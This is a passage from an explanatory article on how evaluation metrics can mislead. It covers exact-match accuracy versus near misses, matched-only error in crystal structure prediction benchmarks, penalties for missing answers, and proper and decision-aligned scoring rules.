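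In the worst layout, the near misses were a good sign of what the model could do. Exact-match accuracy was 38.9%, but 75.6% of answers were within one sentence of the correct one. When McCammon repeated the test and let the model reason before answering, exact-match accuracy rose from 37.2% to between 71% and 77%, depending on the reasoning budget. These results may be close to 75.6% by coincidence, since reasoning could also have corrected some of the larger errors. With the best layout and reasoning, Flash reached 96.1%, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 98.3%.

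Edit distance would have measured these near misses poorly. In one of McCammon's examples, the right start time was 7544330 and the model answered 7558890, the start of the next sentence. Four of the seven digits are wrong, although the answer is only one sentence off. Measuring the error in sentences works better because the model has to choose between sentences.

### Using the measures to forecast abilities

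Exact-match accuracy is the right quantity to forecast when only a complete answer is useful, but low scores give little early warning of improvement. If a model's true accuracy is 0.1%, it has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. It would take about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of at least one success. A score of zero on a small test is therefore weak evidence that a larger model will also fail.

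Edit distance and token accuracy can show progress while exact-match accuracy is still near zero, but even a correct forecast of token accuracy is hard to convert into a forecast of exact-match accuracy. A model with 95% token accuracy on ten-token answers will get about 60% of answers exactly right if its errors are independent, but the share could be anywhere from 50% to 95% depending on how the errors cluster. A forecaster should estimate the relation between the two measures from existing models on the same task, and check whether it changes as models grow.

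Wu and Lo used this approach for multiple-choice questions. They fitted separate trends to the easy and hard questions using only models below the jump, averaged the two forecasts, and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the coming rise, while a standard S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy did not. The method depends on choices such as the shape of the fitted curves, and some alternatives gave poor forecasts.

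The easiest measure to forecast may not be the most informative. Wu and Lo also tried the raw probability of the right option, without dividing it by the total probability of all the options. On arithmetic and the Persian questions, this score rose without a jump and was easier to extrapolate, but it was less closely related to accuracy. One likely reason is that a model can raise it just by learning to reply with one of the listed options, even if it can't identify the right one.

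Training loss is useful for deciding when to test more closely, especially if earlier models gained an ability at a known loss. The experiment by Zhao and others suggests that forecasts near that loss should give the probability that a training run succeeds instead of a single score. If half of the runs reach 90% accuracy and half stay at 10%, the average is 50%, which none of the models would score.

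## Errors averaged over successes only: the case of crystal structure prediction

Most of the error averages discussed so far cover every test item. Researchers who predict crystal structures usually average the error only over predictions that count as successes, so each model's average covers a different set of crystals.

### How evaluators match two crystals

In crystal structure prediction, a model turns a chemical formula into a repeating cell of atoms. Most evaluators compare the prediction with the reference structure using StructureMatcher, a tool in the Python library Pymatgen.

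Martirossyan, Egg and colleagues (2025), in *All that structure matches does not glitter*, describe the procedure. The tool reduces both crystals to their smallest repeating cells, looks for a way to line the cells up, and measures how far apart the corresponding atoms are. It accepts a match only within three tolerances:

- **Length:** the edges of the two cells may differ by up to 30%.
- **Angle:** the angles between the edges may differ by up to 10 degrees.
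- **Site:** the distance between corresponding atoms may be up to 0.5 times the typical atomic spacing, $(V/N)^{1/3}$, where $V$ is the cell's volume and $N$ its number of atoms.

These settings are usual in the field but looser than the tool's defaults of 20%, 5 degrees and 0.3. With a spacing of 3 ångströms, a match may be off by 1.5 ångströms, about the length of a bond in diamond.

Evaluators then report two figures. Jiang and Lai (2026), in *DSADiff*, still use both to present a new model. One is the match rate, $m$. The other is the **matched-only error**, $r$, the average distance over the $mn$ matches among $n$ test crystals:

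$$r = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{\text{matched } i} \frac{\text{RMS distance}_i}{(V_i/N_i)^{1/3}}$$

Papers call this figure RMSE, but it is a plain average of RMSEs, each computed over the atoms in one crystal.

### Different crystals for each model

Suppose model A matches four easy crystals out of ten, each with an error of 0.05. Model B matches the same four, each with an error of 0.04, and also four harder ones, each with an error of 0.20. B's average error over its matches is 0.12, more than twice A's 0.05, even though B is closer on the crystals both models match and matches four more.

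Mistake severity has the mirror image of this flaw. A model can lower its severity by adding mild mistakes, and it can lower its matched-only error by losing its worst matches. The mean error over all crystals would be

$$m r + (1 - m)u$$

where $u$ is the average distance of the predictions that don't match. The two published figures give $m$ and $r$ but contain no information about $u$.

Discarding predictions is enough to lower the matched-only error. *OMatG-flash* (Egg, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) lists two sets of scores for several models on MP-20, a dataset of about 45,000 inorganic crystals with up to 20 atoms per cell. One set covers all generated structures, and the other covers only those that pass a validity check. For a model called MCFlow, applying the check to the same predictions lowers the match rate from 70.4% to 64.1% and the matched-only error from 0.0592 to 0.0561.

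Extra guesses can have the opposite effect. In *Atomistic Language Models Understand and Generate Materials*, Edamadaka, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) tested their model, ALM Edit, on MP-20 with one guess per crystal and with the best of 20. The match rate rose from 45.6% to 83.2%, but the matched-only error also rose, from 0.021 to 0.034. If the 20 guesses include the first one, no crystal that matched at first can have a larger error with 20 guesses, so the increase must come from newly matched crystals, whose average error is at least 0.050.

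Edamadaka and colleagues describe ALM Edit's results as state of the art. With one guess, it has the lowest average error on matched crystals in their comparison, but six of the seven earlier models match more crystals. One of them, the large version of MCFlow, matches 64.1% with an error of 0.056. ALM Edit may be more precise, or it may only match easier crystals.

A short calculation shows whether the second explanation is possible. Let model B have the higher match rate and the higher matched-only error. Suppose that B is as precise as A on a share of crystals as large as A's matches, and that B's remaining matches account for the whole gap. Those extra matches must then have an average error of

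$$e^* = \frac{m_B r_B - m_A r_A}{m_B - m_A}$$

For MCFlow and ALM Edit, $e^*$ is 0.143. The site tolerance allows errors up to 0.5, so the extra matches could explain the whole gap, and we can't tell from the published figures which model is more precise on the same crystals. If $e^*$ were above 0.5, the extra matches could not explain the whole gap, and B would also have to be less precise elsewhere.

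### OPAL-Bench and distances over all predictions

In November 2026, Rincón and colleagues released OPAL-Bench, a benchmark that measures the distance between every prediction and its reference structure, whether or not the two match. They retrained six published models, added their own, OPAL-CSP, and had each generate one structure per composition. The benchmark searches for the smallest RMSE by rotating and shifting the predicted atoms and pairing each with a reference atom of the same element. It then takes the median RMSE over the compositions for which all seven models have a valid result, which make up at least 99.8% of each test set.

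Rincón and colleagues also report the two conventional figures. The table shows four of the models on MP-20 and on MPTS-52, a harder dataset with up to 52 atoms per cell:

| Dataset | Model | Match rate | Matched-only error | Median RMSE, all predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP-20 | CrystalFlow | 61.8% | 0.051 | 2.236 Å |
| | FlowMM | 59.8% | 0.063 | 2.194 Å |
| | OPAL-CSP | 55.5% | 0.049 | 2.084 Å |
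| | MatterGen | 29.3% | 0.063 | 2.366 Å |
| MPTS-52 | CrystalFlow | 22.3% | 0.138 | 2.600 Å |
| | FlowMM | 12.5% | 0.212 | 2.630 Å |
| | OPAL-CSP | 17.1% | 0.111 | 2.642 Å |
| | MatterGen | 10.0% | 0.124 | 2.803 Å |

On MPTS-52, OPAL-CSP has a lower matched-only error than CrystalFlow but matches fewer crystals, and CrystalFlow is slightly closer over all predictions. Here $e^*$ is 0.227, so CrystalFlow's extra matches could explain its higher matched-only error. Of the seven models on this dataset, MatterGen has the second-lowest matched-only error but the largest median RMSE. On MP-20, OPAL-CSP matches fewer crystals than CrystalFlow but is closer both over its matches and over all predictions.

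Match rate and matched-only error can rank models in nearly opposite orders. On Carbon-24, a dataset containing only carbon structures, the rank correlation between the two orders is −0.955. OPAL-CSP has the fewest matches (14.7%) and the lowest error (0.277), while FlowLLM ties for the most matches (19.4%) and has the highest error (0.419). The correlation is −0.180 on Perov-5, a set of crystals with the perovskite formula, 0.649 on MP-20, and 0.714 on MPTS-52.

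### Why the two RMSEs are hard to compare

The last two columns of the table cover different predictions and also measure error differently. The matched-only error is a mean of distances scaled by atomic spacing, and it compares each prediction with one fixed reference. OPAL-Bench reports a median in ångströms and compares each prediction with the closest known structure of the same composition. The two also align the crystals differently, which seems to matter a great deal.

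On MP-20, CrystalFlow matches 61.8% of the crystals, so 38.2% of its predictions are misses. But half of its predictions have an RMSE of at least 2.236 ångströms, so at least 11.8% of them must be matches that are this far from the reference. Under a site tolerance of 0.5, a match could be that far off only if the atomic spacing were at least 4.47 ångströms, or about 89 cubic ångströms per atom, which is several times the usual figure for inorganic crystals. Many predictions must therefore be close to the reference under one alignment and far from it under the other.

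A likely reason is that OPAL-Bench's published formula treats the atoms in one cell as a rigid cluster. It allows rotations, shifts and swaps of identical atoms, but not other choices of cell or moves of single atoms to equivalent places in neighbouring cells. In a repeating crystal, an atom just inside the left face of the cell is almost in the same place as one just inside the right face, but the formula treats them as nearly a full cell apart. Two descriptions of the same crystal could therefore have a large RMSE between them.

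If so, OPAL-CSP's lead of 0.15 ångströms on MP-20 may partly reflect how the models place atoms within the cell rather than how well they predict the crystal. CrystalFlow's lead on MPTS-52 is only 0.04 ångströms, or 1.6%. Rincón and colleagues estimate that their search for the best alignment overstates the average RMSE by 2% to 4%, so a lead this small is weak evidence that CrystalFlow's errors are smaller.

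### 571 tolerance settings

Rincón and colleagues avoid the match rate because it depends on the tolerances. When they recalculated the match rates of four published models on MPTS-52 under 571 randomly chosen tolerance settings, each model's rate ranged from about 0 to 85%.

| Pair | Settings where the first is ahead | Settings where the second is ahead | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrystalFlow and DiffCSP | 445 | 126 | 22.1% |
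| CDVAE and MatterGen | 115 | 455 | 20.1% |
| CrystalFlow and MatterGen | 495 | 76 | 13.3% |
| CDVAE and DiffCSP | 39 | 532 | 6.8% |
| CDVAE and CrystalFlow | 0 | 571 | 0% |
| DiffCSP and MatterGen | 571 | 0 | 0% |

The reversal rate is the share of settings in which the model that usually scores worse scores better. Most reversals come from changes in the site tolerance, much as geolocation models swap ranks when their error curves cross.

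These rates depend on the range of settings tested, which went up to 85 degrees for angle tolerances and 95% for length tolerances. Few researchers would accept a match that loose, so 22.1% probably overstates how often a reasonable change of tolerance would reverse a ranking. Rincón and colleagues argue that small changes from the standard setting are enough to reverse one. But the four pairs that reverse are 5.8 to 12.3 percentage points apart at that setting, and a small change seems unlikely to close those gaps. The sweep is good evidence that a match rate means little without its tolerances, but weaker evidence that the usual rankings are arbitrary.

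### Close positions and physical properties

Even a perfect alignment would not settle whether a close structure is a useful one. OPAL-Bench therefore also compares five physical properties:

- density
- the local surroundings of the atoms
- the X-ray diffraction pattern
- formation energy, the energy of the crystal relative to its separate elements
- formation energy after relaxation, a simulation that lets the atoms and the cell move towards a nearby low-energy arrangement

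Rincón and colleagues looked at compositions with a single known structure, so that every measure used the same reference. The rank correlations between the geometric distances and the two energy errors ranged from 0.06 to 0.44 across Perov-5, MP-20 and MPTS-52. The correlations for density and diffraction were close to zero on MP-20 and MPTS-52.

Part of this weak link may come from the alignment. If the choice of cell adds noise to the geometric distances, they will correlate less with anything else. But some of the disagreement is clearly real. On MPTS-52, FlowLLM's median RMSE is only 7% above the best model's, but its median error in formation energy is 3,264 electronvolts per atom, while every other model's is below 1. FlowLLM places some atoms almost on top of each other, which gives the structure an enormous energy. Small shifts also matter in real materials. Edamadaka and colleagues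 note that different crystal forms of titanium dioxide differ only slightly in the distances between atoms but have clearly different electronic properties.

A high match rate doesn't guarantee accurate properties. Of the seven models, CrystalFlow matches the most crystals on MP-20 but has the largest median error in density. Its median error in formation energy is 0.298 electronvolts per atom, against 0.028 for OPAL-CSP. After relaxation, this error falls to less than 0.0001, the smallest of the seven. Many of CrystalFlow's structures seem to be inaccurate in detail but close enough to relax to the right energy.

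### Several right answers for one composition

All of these scores require a known correct structure, but one composition can form several structures, called polymorphs. Calcium carbonate, for example, crystallises as calcite, aragonite and vaterite. The conventional match rate counts a prediction as wrong if it reproduces a different polymorph from the one in the test set.

Martirossyan and colleagues found that this problem affects almost all of Perov-5. Of its 18,928 structures, 18,564 form pairs with the same composition but different arrangements. The usual random split separates many of these pairs, so 2,214 of the 3,785 test structures have a partner in the training set. A model that has learned the partner well will tend to generate it instead of the test structure.

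This may explain why six of the seven models in OPAL-Bench have almost the same match rate on Perov-5, between 50.7% and 52.3%. Two other models that also receive the reference crystal's symmetry have match rates of about 98%. The symmetry can reveal which of the two polymorphs is the reference.

Martirossyan and colleagues propose a different rate, METRe, short for "match everyone to reference". It compares every reference structure with every generated structure and gives the share of references that have at least one match. Counting references rather than generated structures prevents a model from scoring well by repeatedly producing one polymorph. If every composition has only one structure, METRe equals the ordinary match rate.

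On a version of Carbon-24 without duplicates, DiffCSP's structures have an ordinary match rate of 21.2% but a METRe rate of 98.2%. All eight models tested on this version have METRe rates between 97.6% and 98.5%, so the measure hardly separates them. METRe compares each of the roughly 850 carbon structures in the test set with about 850 generated ones, which resembles top-k accuracy with a very long list of guesses. The loose tolerances also make matching easier. At the standard setting, only 3% to 4% of the original Carbon-24 structures would count as distinct from one another, so one generated structure can match many references.

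OPAL-Bench instead takes one prediction per composition and compares it with the closest known polymorph. A model therefore needs to find only one valid structure, whereas METRe rewards finding all of them. More references also make a small distance easier to achieve, just as more guesses do in best-of-k scoring. On Carbon-24, the same OPAL-CSP predictions have a median RMSE of 1.28 ångströms with one randomly chosen reference per composition and 0.89 ångströms with all of them.

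Neither approach can recognise a valid polymorph that is missing from the dataset. Rincón and colleagues used detailed quantum-mechanical calculations to examine one composition, lithium niobate. The predictions of four models relaxed to the same energy level, 0.036 to 0.041 electronvolts per atom below the reference's. A lower energy usually means a more stable crystal, but the benchmark scores the difference as an error.

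### A penalty for every miss

Martirossyan and colleagues also propose a single score that covers all references. Their **corrected RMSE**, or cRMSE, gives each miss a fixed error $s$ instead of leaving it out:

$$\text{cRMSE} = m r + (1 - m)s = m(r - s) + s$$

Here $m$ is the match rate or the METRe rate, and the penalty $s$ replaces the unknown distance $u$ in the formula for the mean error. Martirossyan and colleagues set $s$ equal to the site tolerance, 0.5, so a miss counts as much as the worst match the tool would accept.

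Two models on the original Perov-5 split show what the score changes. DiffCSP finds 57.7% of the references with an error of 0.072, and a version of a model called OMatG finds 85.1% with an error of 0.366. Their scores are

$$0.577 \times (0.072 - 0.5) + 0.5 \approx 0.253$$

$$0.851 \times (0.366 - 0.5) + 0.5 \approx 0.386$$

DiffCSP has a better cRMSE than OMatG, although it matches far fewer reference structures. Martirossyan and colleagues tuned OMatG for the highest match rate on this dataset, which seems to have produced many loose matches.

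The order depends on the penalty. Setting the two scores equal and solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{0.851 \times 0.366 - 0.577 \times 0.072}{0.851 - 0.577} \approx 0.985$$

If the matches stay the same and the penalty rises above 0.985, OMatG has the better score. Each miss would then cost about as much as an error of one full atomic spacing. (Loosening the site tolerance along with the penalty would add matches and change both $m$ and $r$.)

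This is the same formula as the one for $e^*$. The model with more matches has the better cRMSE exactly when $e^*$ is below the penalty:

| Dataset | Fewer matches | More matches | $e^*$ | cRMSE at a penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP-20 | ALM Edit | MCFlow, large | 0.143 | 0.282 and 0.216 |
| MP-20 | OPAL-CSP | CrystalFlow | 0.069 | 0.250 and 0.223 |
| MPTS-52 | OPAL-CSP | CrystalFlow | 0.227 | 0.433 and 0.419 |
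| Perov-5 | DiffCSP | OMatG | 0.985 | 0.253 and 0.386 |

In the first three rows, the model with more matches wins, and would win at any penalty of 0.5 or more. In the Perov-5 row, $e^*$ is above 0.5, so OMatG's extra matches can't be the only reason for its high error. Even if all the extra matches had the maximum error of 0.5, its other matches would have an average error of 0.30, about four times DiffCSP's.

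Egg and colleagues provide a case where no plausible penalty changes which model has the lower cRMSE. On a version of MP-20 that keeps polymorphs in the same part of the split, their model has the highest METRe rate in their comparison, 71.1% against 70.9% for the runner-up, Crystalite. But its cRMSE is 0.221, compared with 0.174 for Crystalite. These figures imply matched-only errors of about 0.108 and 0.040, so the penalty would have to be about 21 before the lead of 0.2 percentage points outweighed the difference in matched-only error.

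### A fixed penalty or no threshold

cRMSE and OPAL-Bench both include the failures, but they can still rank models differently. On MP-20, CrystalFlow has a better cRMSE than OPAL-CSP, while OPAL-CSP has the lower median RMSE over all predictions.

Rincón and colleagues object to any score that depends on matching tolerances, and cRMSE depends on all three. The site tolerance both determines which predictions match and sets the penalty for a miss. Because this penalty is fixed, a structure just outside the tolerance scores the same as one with overlapping atoms. When few predictions match, the penalty makes up most of the score. On MPTS-52, CrystalFlow and OPAL-CSP both miss more than three-quarters of the crystals, so their cRMSEs are close to 0.5 and to each other.

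OPAL-Bench distinguishes between misses, but its median may not change when the match rate does. If a model matches 22% of crystals, its median prediction is probably a miss, and the model could double its match rate to 44% without changing the median. Researchers who drop the matching threshold also still have to make other choices, including how to align the crystals, which polymorph to use as the reference, and whether to report a mean or a median.

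A threshold makes sense when the next step either succeeds or fails. Egg and colleagues assume that researchers will relax every generated structure before using it, so they argue that a prediction mainly needs to be close enough to relax to the right crystal, and that its exact starting positions matter less. CrystalFlow's results on MP-20 fit this argument because its large energy errors almost disappear after relaxation. For someone who uses the structures without relaxing them, OPAL-CSP's much smaller energy error is a better reason to prefer it than its lead in median RMSE, which may depend on the alignment.

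### Parsable answers and retrieved rows

Language-model tests have the same problem when evaluators leave out answers that a scoring program can't read. Suppose model A gives 50 readable answers to 100 questions and 40 of them are right, while model B gives 98 readable answers and 60 are right. A's accuracy is 80% and B's is 61% if evaluators count only readable answers, but A's is 40% and B's is 60% if they count all the questions.

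The same omission can lower an average distance. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards*, compared their model with Llama-3.2-90B on IMAGEO-Bench, which tests how well models guess where photographs were taken. Llama appeared to have smaller mean and median errors, but those figures covered only its successful responses, which were 46% of the total. Their own model's success rate was 99%. If Llama failed mostly on hard photographs, its errors were averaged over an easier set.

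*TOPBENCH* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar average for questions about tables. In one task, a model must select the top candidates from a list, such as the customers likely to receive the largest insurance payouts, and predict a number for each. The paper reports recall, the share of the correct rows that the model returns, and calculates the numerical error only over rows that match the reference. The seven general-purpose models have recalls between 0.31 and 0.54, so the error leaves out about half or more of the correct rows.

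In these results, the models with higher recall also have lower numerical errors, so the ranking does not reverse. Two specialised models returned none of the right rows, and Ji and colleagues list the error for both as 1.00, the highest possible value. Complete failure therefore seems to be penalised, as a miss is in cRMSE. But if a model finds only one of ten right rows, the formula calculates its error from that row alone.

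## How to choose measures and report them

Evaluators often choose measures by habit. In *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation*, Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein (2025) looked at how organizers of image analysis competitions between 2018 and 2022 explained their choice of measures. In a quarter of the competitions, organizers said that the measure was common, and in more than half they gave no reason. It is better to choose measures based on what the user does with the answer, and to fix the scoring rules before any results come in.

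### What a miss costs the user

The evaluator should write down who will use the answer and what that person loses from a miss of each size. The losses point to a primary measure, which decides which model is better:

| Effect of a miss | Primary measure |
|---|---|
| Any wrong answer fails, as with a door code | Exact-match accuracy |
| An answer works up to a known distance | Accuracy within that distance |
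| The loss grows in proportion to the distance | Mean error |
| The loss grows faster than the distance | RMSE, or a loss fitted to the real costs |
| The user can check k candidates | Top-k accuracy, or best-of-k error if the user can recognise the closest candidate |
| The loss depends on which class the model confuses with which | Average cost, from a table of costs |

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) gives detailed guidance of this kind for biomedical images, which 73 experts agreed on through workshops and repeated surveys. Users first describe their task in a "problem fingerprint", a list of properties such as whether edges matter and how reliable the reference answers are. They then follow a decision tree from these properties to suitable measures. For example, planning radiotherapy requires the exact outline of a tumour, while tracking cells may only require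 their centres, so the measures should differ even though the same network could do both jobs. For the same reason, Maier-Hein and colleagues advise against choosing a measure just because it matches the loss used in training.

When some confusions are worse than others, as with ordered grades, they generally recommend the expected cost. If the classes are as common in the test set as in real use, this is the average

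$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(y_i, \hat{y}_i)$$

where $c(y_i, \hat{y}_i)$ is the cost of answering $\hat{y}_i$ when the truth is $y_i$. With a cost of 1 for every mistake, this is the error rate. With a cost equal to the distance, it is the mean error. Choosing between accuracy and mean error therefore amounts to choosing a table of costs.

The guidance covers only tasks that assign a category to a whole image, an object or a pixel, so it doesn't directly address predictions of numbers, places or molecules. It also rests on expert agreement because, as Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge, no method exists for proving that one set of measures is better than another. But the questions in the fingerprint are useful in other fields, and *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* argues that the common mistakes are much the same across applications.

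### Rules announced before the results

Evaluators should name the primary measure before the test and tell the developers what it is. As Gneiting argued, forecasters can't give their best guess without knowing how they will be scored. When testing a language model, evaluators can put the scoring rule in the prompt, including whether a near miss earns credit. Announcing the measure early also prevents anyone from later picking the one that favours a preferred model.

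The announcement should also cover the reference answers. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, compared retrained versions of two models that find relations between people, places and other things in a document. They measured how much better each model did on relations within one sentence than on relations that span several. With the original reference answers, this gap was 0.031 larger for the first model than for the second. When they scored the same predictions against a revised set that restores missing relations, the first model's gap was 0.005 smaller than the second's, which is effectively a tie.

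### A score for every item

The average should include every test item, with a stated penalty for missing, unreadable or invalid answers. Otherwise a model can improve its average by not giving valid answers to hard items.

Liu and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison between neural networks and a simple method that looks up the most similar known mass spectrum. The look-up method searched only among molecules with the right chemical formula, and the code skipped test spectra that had no such match. On one test set, this left 6,571 of 16,042 spectra, and these were easier than the rest. Liu and colleagues then ran a later version of the method on every item in the official MassSpecGym test. Its top-1 accuracy was 13.1%, above the 9.6% of an older version of a network called MIST but below the 40.3% of a version trained on additional simulated spectra.

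A sensible penalty for a missing answer is the error the user would make without the model. If a traveller without a prediction would assume a wait of 9 minutes, a missing answer can count as an answer of 9. An arbitrary penalty can distort the average, as happened when a missing molecule counted as 100 bond edits. A paper should also report the number of missing answers separately, because some users would rather have no answer than a bad one.

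### Accuracy, mean error and the error curve together

Accuracy and mean error together determine mistake severity, and a few points on the error curve show where two models differ. Afsharrad and colleagues report these figures for models that predict, on a seven-level scale, how strongly a person prefers one chatbot answer to another. They include two earlier training methods, Margin BT and Soft Label, and their own, NLL-Symmetric.

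| Method | Exact | Within 1 level | Within 2 levels | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin BT | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 2.181 |
| Soft Label | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% | 1.725 |
| NLL-Symmetric | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% | 1.060 |

Margin BT is exactly right more often than Soft Label, but its mean error is larger because about 40% of its answers are at least three levels off, compared with 22% of Soft Label's (from the column for two levels). NLL-Symmetric has the best result in every column, so anyone choosing among the three can pick it without deciding how much near misses matter.

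Reinke and colleagues advise against reporting closely related measures together, such as accuracy and error rate, because readers may take them for separate evidence. They cite three competitions that based their final rankings on two identical measures. The same problem arises when a report includes both RMSE and the same RMSE divided by a constant.

### Baselines and paired intervals

A baseline that always gives the same answer shows how much of a score requires no skill. The evaluator should choose that answer from the training data to suit the measure, such as the median for mean error. For answers such as molecules, the baseline can be random guesses instead. In the MassSpecGym results, MolForge's first guess is right 3.3% of the time, while random molecules are never right. But the random molecules are closer to the truth on average, with a graph distance of 21.1 compared with 31.8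 for MolForge.

Another useful baseline is a model that doesn't receive the input. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to pick the right molecule from a list using only the text strings that describe the candidates, without the spectrum. It succeeded 99.7% of the time because the right answers were formatted differently from the others. After they made the format uniform, its accuracy fell to 8.2%. They advise developers to replace every spectrum with a constant and check that performance drops.

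Because all models answer the same items, a confidence interval for the difference between two models should be based on item-by-item comparisons. Separate intervals for each model's accuracy don't account for how often both are right on the same item. For example, Margin BT was exactly right on about 72 of 448 examples and Soft Label on about 58. If they were never right on the same example, the 130 disagreements would split 72 to 58, and two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. If Margin BT was right on all 58 examples that Soft Label got right, the split would be 14 to 0, which two equally good methods would produce about once in 8,000 tests.

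For distances, the evaluator can use the bootstrap to get a 95% confidence interval. The evaluator draws test items at random with replacement, calculates the difference between the models on those items, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

Related items should stay together in these draws. Maier-Hein and colleagues warn against treating several images of one patient as independent. The same problem affects the MassSpecGym leaderboard, where Liu and colleagues drew individual spectra to calculate their intervals. The 17,556 test spectra come from only about 3,000 molecules, so the intervals are probably too narrow. Drawing molecules, each with all its spectra, would be safer.

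### Which rankings survive other choices

Some scoring choices remain debatable even after careful planning. Evaluators can rescore the same predictions with other reasonable tolerances and penalties and report which rankings hold, as crystal researchers did with match tolerances. Reporting that "B is ahead at every tolerance from 1 to 5 km", or the penalty at which two models swap ranks, is more useful than reporting that "B wins".

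Lu and colleagues propose declaring a tie when the alternative scoring rules disagree. On a set of machine translation results, their ties covered all 14 reversals caused by the choice of rule. But 66% of the declared ties for German to English and 88% for Chinese to English were false, roughly the same as with a single scoring rule. On the relation-finding task, the method caught only 3 of 13 reversals. A declared tie is therefore a reason to look at the individual scores, but a ranking may still depend on the scoring rule even when no tie is declared.

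### The same measure in different programs

Two papers can report a measure under the same name but calculate it differently. Liu and colleagues examined 34 papers that used MassSpecGym in its first year. Of the 26 that reported benchmark results, at least 18 had evaluation problems: leaked test data, shortcuts that let a model ignore the spectrum, or errors or inconsistencies in the code.

Scoring models inconsistently could change their rankings even if their predictions stayed the same. A table that counted mirror-image forms of a molecule as different only for FRIGID would place it below its own simpler version, FRIGID-base (4.97% against 8.21%). If only FRIGID were scored with the program setting that triples its graph distance, it would look worse than random molecules. In practice, published distances for three older methods used a different setting from the benchmark's, so other researchers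 had to recalculate them.

Ordinary bugs can matter even more. One combination of MIST and MolForge had a top-1 accuracy of 10.7% when it processed spectra one at a time and 31.8% in batches of 24. Part of the code mishandled the blank entries that fill out a batch. Liu and colleagues also suspected leaked data, because they couldn't reproduce the higher score by following the documented training procedure.

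The auditors recommend that everyone use the same scoring program with fixed versions and settings, and they have released one. Developers should also publish their predictions so that others can rescore them. Some of the auditors helped create the benchmark or FRIGID, so the audit isn't independent, but it halved FRIGID's own reported accuracy. In the molecule generation task, the corrections changed many scores but didn't substantially change the ranking of the methods.

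### What a proper scoring rule adds

If a model gives probabilities for all possible answers, the evaluator can calculate the best single guess for any measure, whether that is the mode, the median or the mean. The evaluator can also score the probabilities themselves.

A **proper scoring rule** scores probabilities so that forecasters can't expect to do better by reporting something other than what they believe. The Brier score is an example. If a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain, reporting 70% gives an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 100% gives 0.30, and 50% gives 0.25. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between 70% and 100%, because both count as a prediction of rain.

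For numbers, the continuous ranked probability score also takes distance into account. If $G(x)$ is the forecast probability that the true value is at most $x$, the score is

$$\int \big(G(x) - \mathbf{1}(y \le x)\big)^2\,dx$$

For a single guess, the continuous ranked probability score equals the absolute error. In the bus example, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for 0, 8 and 10 minutes, the best single guess has an expected score of 3.8 minutes. Reporting all three probabilities improves the expected score to 2.34 minutes, because the report includes the uncertainty that a single guess leaves out.

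A proper scoring rule gives the true probabilities the best expected score, but real models are imperfect, and two proper rules can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

### Decision-aligned evaluation

In June 2026, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, proposed a way to find out which users a measure suits. Let $\theta$ describe a decision, such as the relative cost of two mistakes. Let $L_\theta(f, y)$ be the loss of a user who faces that decision and acts in the best way according to the model's probabilities $f$, when the true answers are $y$. A measure $M$, with lower values better, is **decision-aligned** if there are weights $\pi(\theta)$ on the decisions such that, for any true answers, some strictly increasing function $h$ gives

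$$h\big(M(f, y)\big) = \int L_\theta(f, y)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

for every possible set of predictions. Schneider and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to ranking models exactly as their weighted average loss does, including ties.

The weights reveal what a measure assumes. Suppose a doctor treats a patient when the predicted probability of illness is above $c$, where an unnecessary treatment costs $c$ and a missed illness costs $1 - c$. If the patient is ill and the prediction was $f$, the loss is $1 - c$ for every $c$ from $f$ upwards. Giving every cost ratio the same weight of 2 yields

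$$\int_f^1 2(1-c)\,dc = (1-f)^2$$

which is the Brier score. For accuracy, all the weight is on $c = 0.5$, where both mistakes cost the same. The table shows the main results:

| Measure | Act or don't act | Predict a number or abstain | Pick k items from a pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Assumes equal costs | – | Not aligned |
| Brier score | Weights all cost ratios equally | – | Not aligned |
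| Log score | Gives extreme cost ratios the most weight | Assumes that abstaining usually costs little | Not aligned |
| Mean squared error | – | Aligned only if the user never abstains | Not aligned |
| Expected calibration error | Not aligned | Not aligned | Not aligned |

The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability (or probability density) given to the true answer. Calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies. Picking k items means, for example, choosing ten of a thousand customers to call, which differs from making k guesses about one item. Accuracy fails for this task. If none of the thousand would buy, every choice of ten is equally useless, but a model that gives everyone a 25% chance of buying has an accuracy of 100%, and one that gives everyone a 75% chance has an accuracy of zero.

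Schneider and colleagues' results show that evaluators should state the assumptions behind the common measures. The paper calls these assumptions pathological, which seems too strong, since equal costs are realistic for some decisions and equal weights are defensible when nobody knows the costs.

Schneider and colleagues recommend choosing plausible weights and using the resulting average loss as the measure. In a test with real electricity prices, a wind farm offered power a day ahead only when its forecast was certain enough. They ranked the models by each measure and by earnings, then compared the rankings on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The median agreement with the earnings ranking was 0.16 for two of their measures, 0.09 for mean squared error and −0.16 for the log score. Their measures did best, but 0.16 is weak agreement, and in some of the repeated tests the agreement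 was negative. When prices are available, it is therefore better to calculate the earnings than to rely on a general measure.

Suppose users' tolerances for error are spread evenly from 0 to 20 minutes. The share of users for whom a prediction fails is then its error in minutes divided by 20. In the ten-item example, bus model A has a mean error of 4 minutes, so it fails 4/20 = 20% of the time, while model B has a mean error of 0.8 minutes and fails 0.8/20 = 4% of the time. Mean error suits this group of users, while exact-match accuracy suits a group in which nobody tolerates any error.

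### One score or several

An automatic search for the best training settings needs a single number to rank them. When two measures matter, developers can combine them, for example as accuracy minus $\lambda$ times the mean error. For the bus models this gives

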